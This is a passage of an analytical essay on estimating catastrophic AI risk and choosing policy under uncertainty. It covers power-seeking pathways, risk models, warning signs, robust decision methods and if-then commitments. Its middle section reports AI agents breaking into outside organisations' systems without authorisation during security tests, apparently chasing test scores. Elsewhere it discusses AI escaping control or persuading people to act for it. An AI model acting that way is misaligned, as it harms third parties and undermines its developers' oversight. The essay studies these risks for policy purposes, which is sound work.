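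The groups also disagree about how to treat such uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk *speculative* if further research might show that it is zero. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave an asteroid a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and later measurements ruled it out. Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment speculative, but not nuclear war. The AI Futures Project team answer that forecasters face both kinds of uncertainty with both misalignment and nuclear war. They also warn against treating a risk as zero because nobody is sure of it, as some commentators did with COVID-19 in early 2020.

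The warning is right. While 2% was the astronomers' best estimate, the sensible response was to treat the risk as 2% and keep observing. But the COVID-19 comparison makes the case for AI look stronger than it is, because in March 2020 people could measure the trend in the harm itself by counting infections and deaths. The trends in AI are measurements of what systems can do. Astronomers could refine their estimate with telescopes, but nobody has a comparable instrument for finding out whether a future AI system will turn against its developers.

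### Multiplying the steps

Forecasters can handle a long pathway by estimating each step separately. Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, did this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, first released in 2021. He asked how likely AI systems were to cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 through seeking power in ways that nobody intended. He estimated the probability of each step assuming that the earlier steps had happened.

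| Step | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can affordably build highly capable AI systems that plan and understand how to gain power | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use such systems | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in this way and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
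| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the answer to 5%, but in May 2022 he wrote that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. Faster progress in capabilities can't explain the whole increase. With his other probabilities unchanged, certainty about the first step would have raised the total to only 7.9%, and certainty about the first two to 9.9%. He must also have assigned a higher probability to at least one of the later steps, and trends in compute and benchmark scores don't directly measure any of those.

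The estimate is now mainly of historical interest, but people still argue about the method. One objection is that a long chain of steps makes the risk look too small because it describes only one route to catastrophe.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats misuse by people, careless organisations and competition between developers as separate routes to disaster, alongside AI systems that pursue unintended goals. Blocking one route doesn't block the rest. If Carlsmith's route had a probability of 5% and four others had 2% each, the total would be about 12%, assuming the routes were independent. They probably aren't independent, since most need very capable AI, and routes that tend to occur together add less to the total.

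A chain of probabilities can also mislead if the forecaster forgets that each step assumes the earlier ones have happened. Nate Silver made roughly this mistake about Donald Trump in 2015. If AI systems have already done $1 trillion of damage by seeking power, their developers have failed badly at controlling them, so the next step is likelier than it looks from today.

The opposite objection is that people give each step too high a probability. Someone who knows nothing about a step may consider 50% a neutral answer. Six steps at 50% give 1.6%, so this person can't arrive at a very small risk, however weak the story is. Dividing the same story into twelve steps at 50% would give 0.02%, so the supposedly neutral answer depends on how many steps the author chooses.

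Critics may also have specific reasons to doubt a step. Narayanan and Kapoor say in their guide that people can control AI systems without solving alignment, and that this doesn't seem especially hard. Someone who agreed might cut the probability of Carlsmith's fifth step from 40% to 2%, which would lower the total to about 0.26%. "AI 2027" argues that such controls will work on weaker systems but fail on much more capable ones. Nobody can yet test this on the more capable systems.

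The two objections change the answer in opposite directions, and neither shows by how much. The chain can still help identify which evidence would resolve a disagreement. If two people disagree only about the fifth step, more benchmark results won't settle it, but experiments on controlling AI systems might.

### Are the pathways becoming measurable?

Evidence is beginning to emerge on some of the steps, with the most on how AI affects AI research. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The figures also measure who does the work, not how fast the research goes.

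A simple formula shows how different those can be. If AI takes over a share f of the work and does it instantly, the rest still takes as long as before, so research goes

1 / (1 − f)

times as fast. At 26% the speed-up is at most 1.35. It is 2 at 50%, 10 at 90% and 100 at 99%. This helps explain why both groups in the joint statement expect only moderate acceleration while people still do part of the research, and why the "AI 2027" authors expect so much more once they do none of it. The formula assumes a fixed list of tasks. Cheap AI labour might also make it worthwhile to run experiments that nobody would otherwise have run.

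Whether the feedback accelerates depends on how much each improvement helps with the next. If the first doubling of capability takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, all the doublings fit within two years, and some physical limit has to interrupt the growth before capability becomes infinite. If each doubling instead takes 10% longer than the one before, the fifth takes nearly 18 months and there is no explosion. Genewein and colleagues expect obstacles to slow growth well before it becomes infinite, but write that nobody knows when they will begin to matter. A forecaster would need to observe several doublings to tell the two cases apart, and in the first case most of the two years would have passed by then.

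Evidence from inside AI companies would help most. Sarma and colleagues mention records of code changes and internal measures of productivity, but the companies keep these private. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has sped up is consistent with AI speeding up AI research to some extent. But according to a reader's comment on Second Thoughts, the "AI 2027" team judged overall progress to be about 65% as fast as in their scenario, while the boost from AI to AI research was only 17% of what they had predicted by that point. If so, AI was speeding up AI research much less than the overall pace suggested.

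There is now also evidence about AI systems that act against their developers' wishes. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents had broken into outside organisations' computer systems without authorisation during security tests. METR investigated the OpenAI case and found that the agents seemed mainly focused on how the test scored them. Anthropic said its tests had been misconfigured, which makes it harder to tell whether the agents had an unwanted goal or were mistaken about what was allowed.

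These incidents bear most directly on Carlsmith's fourth step, because systems in operation did real damage while pursuing something their developers hadn't intended, though the damage was far below $1 trillion. We can't estimate how often such incidents happen until someone reports how many similar runs passed without trouble. The incidents provide little evidence about the fifth step, since the agents didn't gain lasting power over anyone.

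They do offer some evidence about how institutions respond. In the OpenAI case, the victim announced the attack before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI then contained them and paused some of its training. The harm came before detection, but people were still able to correct the problem. We can't assume the same sequence would work with a system that was better at hiding or whose first attack did irreversible damage.

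### From capability scores to risk models

Engineers who build nuclear plants and aircraft have long used *risk models* to connect separate pieces of evidence. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a risk model as a combination of scenarios that trace the steps from a source of danger to a harm and estimates of how likely and severe each scenario is. Capability scores are inputs to the model. Touzet and colleagues complain that published estimates of AI risk mostly cover only such inputs.

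Suppose 50 criminal groups a year use an AI model to attack companies, the model raises their chance of success from 1% to 3%, and a successful attack costs £20 million. The model adds an average of one successful attack a year, or £20 million of damage. A test of the model's hacking ability might help estimate the rise from 1% to 3%. Estimates of the number of groups and the cost of an attack have to come from police, insurers and victims.

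Dependencies between steps can matter more than the probability of each step. Suppose a company has two safeguards, each of which fails 10% of the time. If they fail independently, both fail together 1% of the time. But if both rely on the same AI model, a defect in that model might disable them together. If this happens 5% of the time and the remaining failures are independent, both fail together about 5.3% of the time, although each still fails 10% of the time. Touzet and colleagues note that published work on AI risk tends to overlook such dependencies.

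Risk managers in five industries, including aviation and finance, combine probability estimates with firm guarantees against the worst events. An engineer can sometimes prove that a part will hold under a given load. Developers can't offer similar proofs for today's AI systems, because training produces a mass of numbers that nobody designed individually and few people can interpret.

Risk models work best for repeated harms such as fraud and hacking, where records exist for many of the steps. For extinction, they can show which numbers are missing but can't supply them. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that even an unprecedented disaster wouldn't automatically kill everyone, because people live in many places and some would adapt. A forecaster who predicts extinction has to explain why the survivors would die too. A permanent loss of human control needs a different explanation, because it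 could happen gradually, without any disaster, as people hand over more and more decisions. Sienicki and Sienicki don't give a probability for either outcome.

### Waiting for red flags

If nobody can estimate the later steps, a government could watch for them and act when they begin to happen. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues propose something close to this in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. They accept that extinction by a superintelligent AI is possible, and they support some research on it, but they don't think it should be a global priority until there are signs that it is becoming realistic.

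One analysis looks for warning signs in the ways one species has driven another to extinction, by competing for resources, hunting it or changing its environment. AI can't currently do any of these on its own. It depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs, so before it could do without them, somebody would have to automate mining, shipping, power stations and chip factories. That would take a long time and be hard to miss. Another warning sign would be a government giving AI systems control of weapons of mass destruction. The analysis also counts any expansion of AI's infrastructure as a checkpoint, because people have to build the data centres.

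Like the precursors that forecasters look for, these red flags don't require anyone to agree on a probability first. They also rightly direct attention to the steps between capability and catastrophe.

The list of red flags covers only some of the routes to catastrophe. An AI system that needs people to run its power stations has a reason to keep those people working, but not necessarily to leave them free or to protect everyone else. It might also persuade or pay people to do what it can't do itself. Richards and colleagues recommend better public education and tools against manipulation, which would help as a defence but wouldn't provide a checkpoint.

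A checkpoint also needs a threshold set in advance, because otherwise each new data centre will look like a small addition to the last. According to Sarma and colleagues, the largest technology companies were already spending more than $300 billion a year on AI infrastructure, and hardly anyone treated that as a warning sign of extinction. Sarma and colleagues suggest more definite triggers for reconsidering plans, such as AI systems completing software projects that take several weeks on their own, or automating more than half of AI research.

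Early triggers like these leave more time to act but are weaker evidence of danger. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 1%, and that an early warning sign would appear in 90% of the futures that lead to catastrophe and in 50% of those that don't. Seeing the sign raises the estimated risk only to 1.8%. A later sign, such as AI systems running most of the economy without people, might appear in 90% of the catastrophic futures but in only 1% of the others, so seeing it would raise the estimate to about 48%. But if the government needs five years to prepare and the later sign appears two years before the catastrophe, a government that waits for that sign will start three years too late.

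## Preparing without pathway probabilities

A government that waits for clear signs of an AI catastrophe may start preparing too late, but if it acts sooner, it has no reliable probability to guide it. It can instead look for a robust option, one that does acceptably well across many different futures. Planners in American defence and Dutch flood protection already work this way.

### Robust decision making

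Researchers at RAND developed the best-known method for finding such options, called robust decision making. Planners usually predict the future first and then choose the best plan for it. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, recommend working backwards from a plan to the futures in which it would fail:

1. The people involved list their goals and options.
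2. Analysts generate hundreds or thousands of varied futures by changing the assumptions in a computer model.
3. They find the futures in which each option fails and work out what those futures have in common.
4. The group revises the options to deal with these failures, and the analysts test them again.
5. The group sets signposts, which are trends or events that will prompt a review once the plan is under way.

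*Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics*, an essay for the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, uses flood walls as an example. A first round of tests might lead planners to a wall layout they hadn't considered.

Lempert and colleagues applied the method to a water agency in Southern California. In 2005 the agency planned to use 75% more groundwater and 600% more recycled water, without considering climate change. The researchers tested the plan in 200 futures and counted it as a failure if the total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above the agency's best estimate. The plan failed in nearly 120 of them. High costs came from a combination of three conditions: rainfall dropped by at least 10%, less of that rain reached underground stores, and climate change affected imported water more than the agency expected.

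The researchers then kept the plan's first steps but had the agency compare supply with demand every five years and act if the gap grew too large. This reduced the failures to about 30, and adding more recycling and storing surplus water for dry years reduced them to 25. Nobody had to agree on the probability of a drier climate, and Lempert and colleagues report that even customers who doubted climate change came to support the plan.

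In their second example, Congress had to decide in 2007 whether to renew a guarantee, introduced after the attacks of 11 September 2001, that protected insurers against very large terrorist losses. Two government bodies estimated that renewal would cost taxpayers money, but they had assumed that a future Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after an attack. When the RAND team varied that payment from 0% to 100% of losses, along with 16 other assumptions, the guarantee saved money across a wide range of cases. Congress could therefore make a reasonable choice without knowing what its successors would do.

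Both accounts come from the method's developers, and the water plan's successes are in simulated futures. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, describes the aim as better decisions rather than better predictions, but nobody will know for decades whether long-range plans made this way turn out better. The water agency also had a usable model of its own supplies. Nobody has a comparable model for calculating the consequences of assumptions about AI, and a badly wrong model would lead planners to fix the wrong weaknesses.

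### Three rules for choosing

Planners who know where each option fails still have to choose between them. Suppose a government scores three options in each of three futures. The scores here are invented. Higher scores are better, and each already accounts for the option's cost.

| Option | AI progress slows | Progress continues without a crisis | Severe AI crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 5 | 10 | 0 |
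| Prepare | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| Restrict | 3 | 3 | 6 |

Here are three rules that don't need probabilities:

- *Maximin* means choosing the option with the best worst score. The worst scores are 0 for waiting, 2 for preparing and 3 for restricting, so the government restricts.
- *Minimax regret* means keeping the largest regret as small as possible. Regret is the gap between an option's score and the best score available in the same future. The largest regrets are 6 for waiting, 4 for preparing and 7 for restricting, so the government prepares.
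- *Satisficing* means deciding what score is good enough and choosing the option that reaches it in the most futures. If 5 is good enough, waiting reaches it in two futures and the others in one each, so the government waits.

The rules lead to three different choices because each leaves out different information. Maximin gives no weight to the seven points that restricting loses if there is no crisis. Under satisficing, a score of 0 in a crisis counts the same as a score of 4, which is a serious drawback if 0 stands for extinction.

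Adding a better option can matter more than the choice of decision rule. Suppose the government prepares and also passes a law that lets it restrict training if an agreed warning sign appears. This option scores 4, 7 and 5. Its worst score is the highest of any option, its maximum regret is the smallest, and it ties with waiting under satisficing. But the crisis score of 5 depends on the warning coming in time. If it doesn't, that score falls to 2 and the option is no better than ordinary preparation.

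### Do likelihoods come back in?

Critics can object that officials implicitly judge likelihood when they choose which futures to include. If officials add two more versions of the severe crisis to the table, with the same scores, restricting reaches 5 in three of the five futures and waiting in only two. Satisficing then favours restricting, although nobody has learned anything about AI. Copies don't change the result under maximin or minimax regret, but adding one extreme future can. Officials also judge likelihood when they leave a future out. Narayanan and Kapoor remark that governments don't worry much about alien invasions, and a planner who omits them presumably thinks they are too unlikely to matter.

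In *Tough enough?* (2022), the philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad trace this problem to a 1972 operations research paper. It measured the robustness of a first decision by the share of acceptable long-run outcomes it kept open. The paper pointed out that this amounts to treating all outcomes as equally likely and giving each acceptable outcome a value of 1 and every other outcome a value of 0. Mogensen and Thorstad think the objection may be answerable.

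One practical approach is to leave probabilities until the end, then ask what someone would have to believe to prefer each option. Robalino and Lempert did this in a climate study that Mogensen and Thorstad describe. They compared a carbon tax alone with a tax plus subsidies for cleaner technology, using 1,611 sets of assumptions. The combination did better if severe climate damage and certain departures from standard economics were both at least moderately likely.

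We can do the same with the invented scores. If the two futures without a crisis are equally likely, waiting has the highest average score when the probability of a crisis is below about 29%, and restricting has the highest when it is above about 71%. In between, the best option is to prepare and restrict on a warning. The government still needs to estimate the probability, but a rough estimate may be enough, since two officials who put it at 35% and 65% can support the same law. The government also has to decide how bad a crisis would be. If waiting scored −1,000 in a crisis instead of 0, it would be the best option only when the probability was below about 0.15%.

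Satisficing also needs its own defence, because a planner who wants a robust option could choose the one that is *best* in the most futures instead of settling for "good enough". Mogensen and Thorstad suggest a defence based on approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they find acceptable instead of only their favourite. Suppose a planner compares five options across five futures, treating each future as a voter. One option is best in two futures and disastrous in three. Three others are each best in one future and disastrous in the rest. The last is never best but is acceptable in all five. The first option would win with two votes if only favourites counted, but the last would win with five under approval voting.

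Mogensen and Thorstad also see problems with the alternatives. If a planner optimises for a single best guess, the choice could be catastrophic under other probabilities that fit the evidence equally well. Γ-maxmin judges each option only by its most pessimistic estimate, and under maximality a single estimate can be enough to keep an option acceptable. These are good reasons to consider many estimates together, but the voting comparison still counts every future equally, however terrible the result. A government worried about extinction could also require every option to meet a minimum score in every future, which would combine satisficing with some of maximin's caution.

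### A pilot for AI emergencies

In 2026, Mengesha and colleagues tried out capability-based planning for AI. They had no model to simulate, so they relied on people's judgement. They covered four classes of threat: loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats involving AI, and cyber threats involving AI.

For each class, they chose three questions with two possible answers. The questions for cyber threats were whether anyone intends the harm, whether few or many actors have the AI capability, and whether the AI acts by itself or needs a person's approval. Three questions give eight combinations, so the planners have to consider an accident involving widely available autonomous systems as well as a deliberate attack by one group. They selected scenarios for variety rather than likelihood, and when several fitted a combination, they took the more severe one. This produced 28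 or 29 scenarios (the paper gives both figures).

A capability in this scheme is an action applied to a target, such as cutting off access to an AI model that people are already using. For each capability in each scenario, the team asked whether the scenario called for it, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They then rated its effectiveness and the harm of using it on three-point scales. They kept the scales coarse because a few raters can produce a reliable ranking more easily than precise scores.

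Finally, they ranked the capabilities under five decision rules. The "no-regret" rule counts the scenarios in which a capability would help at least partly without causing severe harm. Each of the other four rules counts only one kind of help: decisive help, help with no downside beyond money and effort, irreplaceable help, or irreplaceable help in existential scenarios. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries came near the top under most rules, but not under the one that counts only decisive help. Mobilising institutions would help decisively in 4% of scenarios (about one), while cutting off a model in use would do so in 32% (about nine).

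Mengesha and colleagues suggest that, if this pattern holds, a government could act before it has agreed on its attitude to risk. The evidence for the pattern is thin. Members of their own team rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice. The agreement also results partly from how they wrote the rules, since four of the five set the same minimum for effectiveness and the one with a higher minimum gave a different order. Broad capabilities also have an advantage, because almost any crisis requires somebody to mobilise institutions.

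Some other results are plausible but equally tentative. In loss-of-control scenarios, a capability was rated both necessary and impossible to improvise in 62% of cases, compared with 36% for cyber threats. Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, so lacking any one of them could ruin the response. But no state has faced such a crisis, and these ratings are informed guesses.

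The pilot can show that a small team can apply the method and produce a list of capabilities with reasons that others can check, but not which capabilities a government should buy, partly because the ratings leave out the price. A full version with 28 scenarios would have 1,820 combinations of scenario and capability, each needing ratings from several experts. The result would be much more convincing if a different team chose its own scenarios and ranked the capabilities similarly. In the meantime, two of the recommendations are cheap and hardly depend on the ratings: the government should choose a lead institution for each type of AI crisis in advance, and check which contacts with AI companies and foreign regulators it could rely on in an emergency.

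### Does complexity favour acting early?

Kolt and colleagues argue that complexity is a reason for precaution, because in a complex system the harms of delay often multiply, while the burdens of precaution often just add up. Closing borders can contain a disease early on, when officials know least about it, but does much less good once the disease has spread and they know more. Similarly, a government that waits for complete evidence about AI may have no effective measure left. One of their examples of acting early is to tighten safety standards as soon as interim tests reveal a dangerous ability.

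Suppose a defect in a popular AI tool causes £1 million of damage in the first week, and the weekly damage then doubles. After ten weeks the total is £1,023 million. A safeguard that costs £5 million a week would cost £50 million over those ten weeks. Delay costs nothing if the alarm is false, so a safeguard that would prevent all the damage breaks even if the alarm has about a 5% chance of being true. Damage that keeps doubling can therefore justify acting on quite weak evidence, but the government still needs some reason to think the probability is above 5%.

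The assumption that damage keeps multiplying may also be wrong. An epidemic slows when it runs out of people to infect, and if the defective tool could cause at most £40 million of damage, the safeguard would cost more than it saved. A shared defect might instead affect every user at once, leaving no early stage in which to act. Researchers have measured exponential trends in AI inputs and capabilities, not in damage. Acting early helps only if the measure suits the danger, as Britain learned when it faced COVID-19 after preparing for influenza.

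The assumption that precautions have additive costs is reasonable for an extra test or a reporting rule, but much less so for a restriction on AI development, because research builds on earlier research and economic growth compounds. Suppose AI would raise a country's growth from 2% to 3% a year and a permanent ban prevents this. National income would be about 1% lower than without the ban after one year, 9% lower after ten years and 25% lower after thirty. After a one-year pause, income would stay about 1% lower, but the gap wouldn't widen.

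When the damage from AI and the losses from restricting it both compound, the government has to compare how quickly each grows, when it stops growing and whether anyone can reverse it. Damage that doubles every week soon exceeds the loss of one percentage point of economic growth a year. Extinction is also irreversible, whereas a government can lift a ban, although companies and researchers who have moved abroad may not come back. Kolt and colleagues claim only that complexity can support precaution "in certain cases", especially where systems are closely connected. Their argument is fairly convincing for cheap, temporary measures that respond to a specific finding, but it gives little support to a permanent ban.

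### If-then commitments and resilience

An *if-then commitment* is a promise to take a stated measure once a stated capability or event is observed. For example, a company might promise not to release a model that can help a beginner make a biological weapon unless it adds stronger safeguards. Several leading AI developers have made such commitments voluntarily. Mengesha and colleagues compare the tests involved to tripwires, since nobody has to forecast when a model will reach the threshold.

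An if-then commitment makes agreement easier because people don't have to settle when a capability will arrive. Someone who thinks it is decades away can accept a burdensome measure because they don't expect it to take effect soon. But somebody still has to choose the threshold that triggers the measure, and that requires a view about which capabilities would lead to which harms, and how.

Kolt and colleagues see advantages in leaving triggers open. They note that the main regulatory frameworks for AI, including the European Union's AI Act, have ways to adapt but don't specify what information should prompt a change. Detailed rules can't cover every development, and an open standard lets officials respond to surprises, though it also lets them do nothing. A government could use precise triggers for the dangers it understands best and leave officials some discretion over the rest.

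Narayanan and Kapoor instead start by asking whether a policy is helpful even if the risk is negligible. They developed this idea in *AI as Normal Technology* and called it resilience, which means strengthening society's ability to cope with unexpected developments. For instance, to protect people from AI-written phishing emails, they would rely on email filters and secure browsers more than on preventing models from writing the emails.

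The two approaches overlap a good deal. Both need technical expertise in government, reliable reports of accidents and good evidence about what AI systems do. Narayanan and Kapoor want policymaking to respond better to new evidence, and they recommend studying how people's work changes when they use AI. This kind of evidence would also help officials judge whether a capability seen in a laboratory test is dangerous in real use. A secure backup for the power grid would also fit both approaches.

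Narayanan and Kapoor's test resembles the pilot's no-regret rule. Applied strictly, it would exclude any measure that is useful only in a catastrophe. It would also rule out insuring a house against fire, because the premium is wasted if the risk is negligible. Four of the pilot's 13 capabilities were necessary only in existential scenarios. All four were forms of containment, aimed at computing power, AI models, their deployment and infrastructure. A government that adopted only no-regret measures might be well coordinated in such a crisis and still have no way to shut the AI system down. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept some of these capabilities if they also helped with ordinary cyberattacks.

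The sharper conflict is over restricting development. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose such restrictions and argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that keeping AI in a few hands creates single points of failure. Supporters of if-then commitments often want the "then" to include a pause. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection about legitimacy applies if a government makes that pause compulsory, but not if a company pauses voluntarily, because then the state isn't limiting anyone's freedom.

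An observed trigger would partly meet that objection, because a minister could point to a published test result instead of somebody's estimate of the probability of extinction. The company could still ask why that result is dangerous enough to justify a pause, and the answer depends on a pathway that nobody has measured. Sarma and colleagues suggest timing each policy according to the evidence most relevant to it. Security measures should follow changes in capability and take into account whether attackers gain more than defenders, while help for workers can follow observed changes in the labour market. A government could then tighten security early without first deciding whether it will ever limit training.

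### Late triggers and weakened promises

A trigger is useful only if there is enough time to act after it. Suppose AI systems become dangerous when they can complete tasks that take a person 1,000 hours, and the length of task they can complete doubles every four months. If the government tests systems every three months and needs nine months to prepare, up to twelve months could pass between the last test below the trigger and the end of the preparations. Task length could grow eightfold in that time, so the trigger should be no higher than 125 hours. If the doubling time fell to two months, task length could grow 64-fold and the trigger would have to be about 16 hours, which the best systems have already reached.

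A safety margin works only if the government has some idea of how fast progress could become. If the people who expect the fastest takeoff are right, there may be no margin large enough. Sarma and colleagues reply that governments should follow many indicators in real time and look for sudden jumps, since annual assessments would be too slow. Faster monitoring won't help if the response takes years to build, so governments shouldn't wait for a trigger to start preparations with long lead times. California has required developers to report serious AI incidents since January 2026, and New York will do so from January 2027. But Mengesha and colleagues point out that such laws depend on an authority that can act on the reports.

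People can weaken the commitments they make. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but dropped this pledge in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Mengesha and colleagues write that the new policy makes any slowdown depend on verifiable measures by rivals.

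The change is defensible, because a company that stops while the others continue may lose its lead to a less careful competitor without making anyone safer. Mengesha and colleagues accept that a company answerable to its shareholders can't take on that disadvantage alone. The change is therefore stronger evidence against promises that a single company can rewrite than against if-then commitments in general. But promises that depend on rivals can also fail. If three companies will each slow down only when they can verify that the other two are doing so, and they have no way to verify it, none of them will slow down.

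Mengesha and colleagues want governments to harmonise the companies' thresholds, check whether a model has crossed one, and enforce the promised response. The published thresholds differ substantially, and outsiders have no reliable way to confirm that a model has crossed one. Enforcement would make the promises harder to abandon, but it would also turn them into the kind of state restriction that Narayanan and Kapoor oppose. Companies sometimes stop without being forced to, but OpenAI paused in the summer of 2026 only after its agents' break-in.
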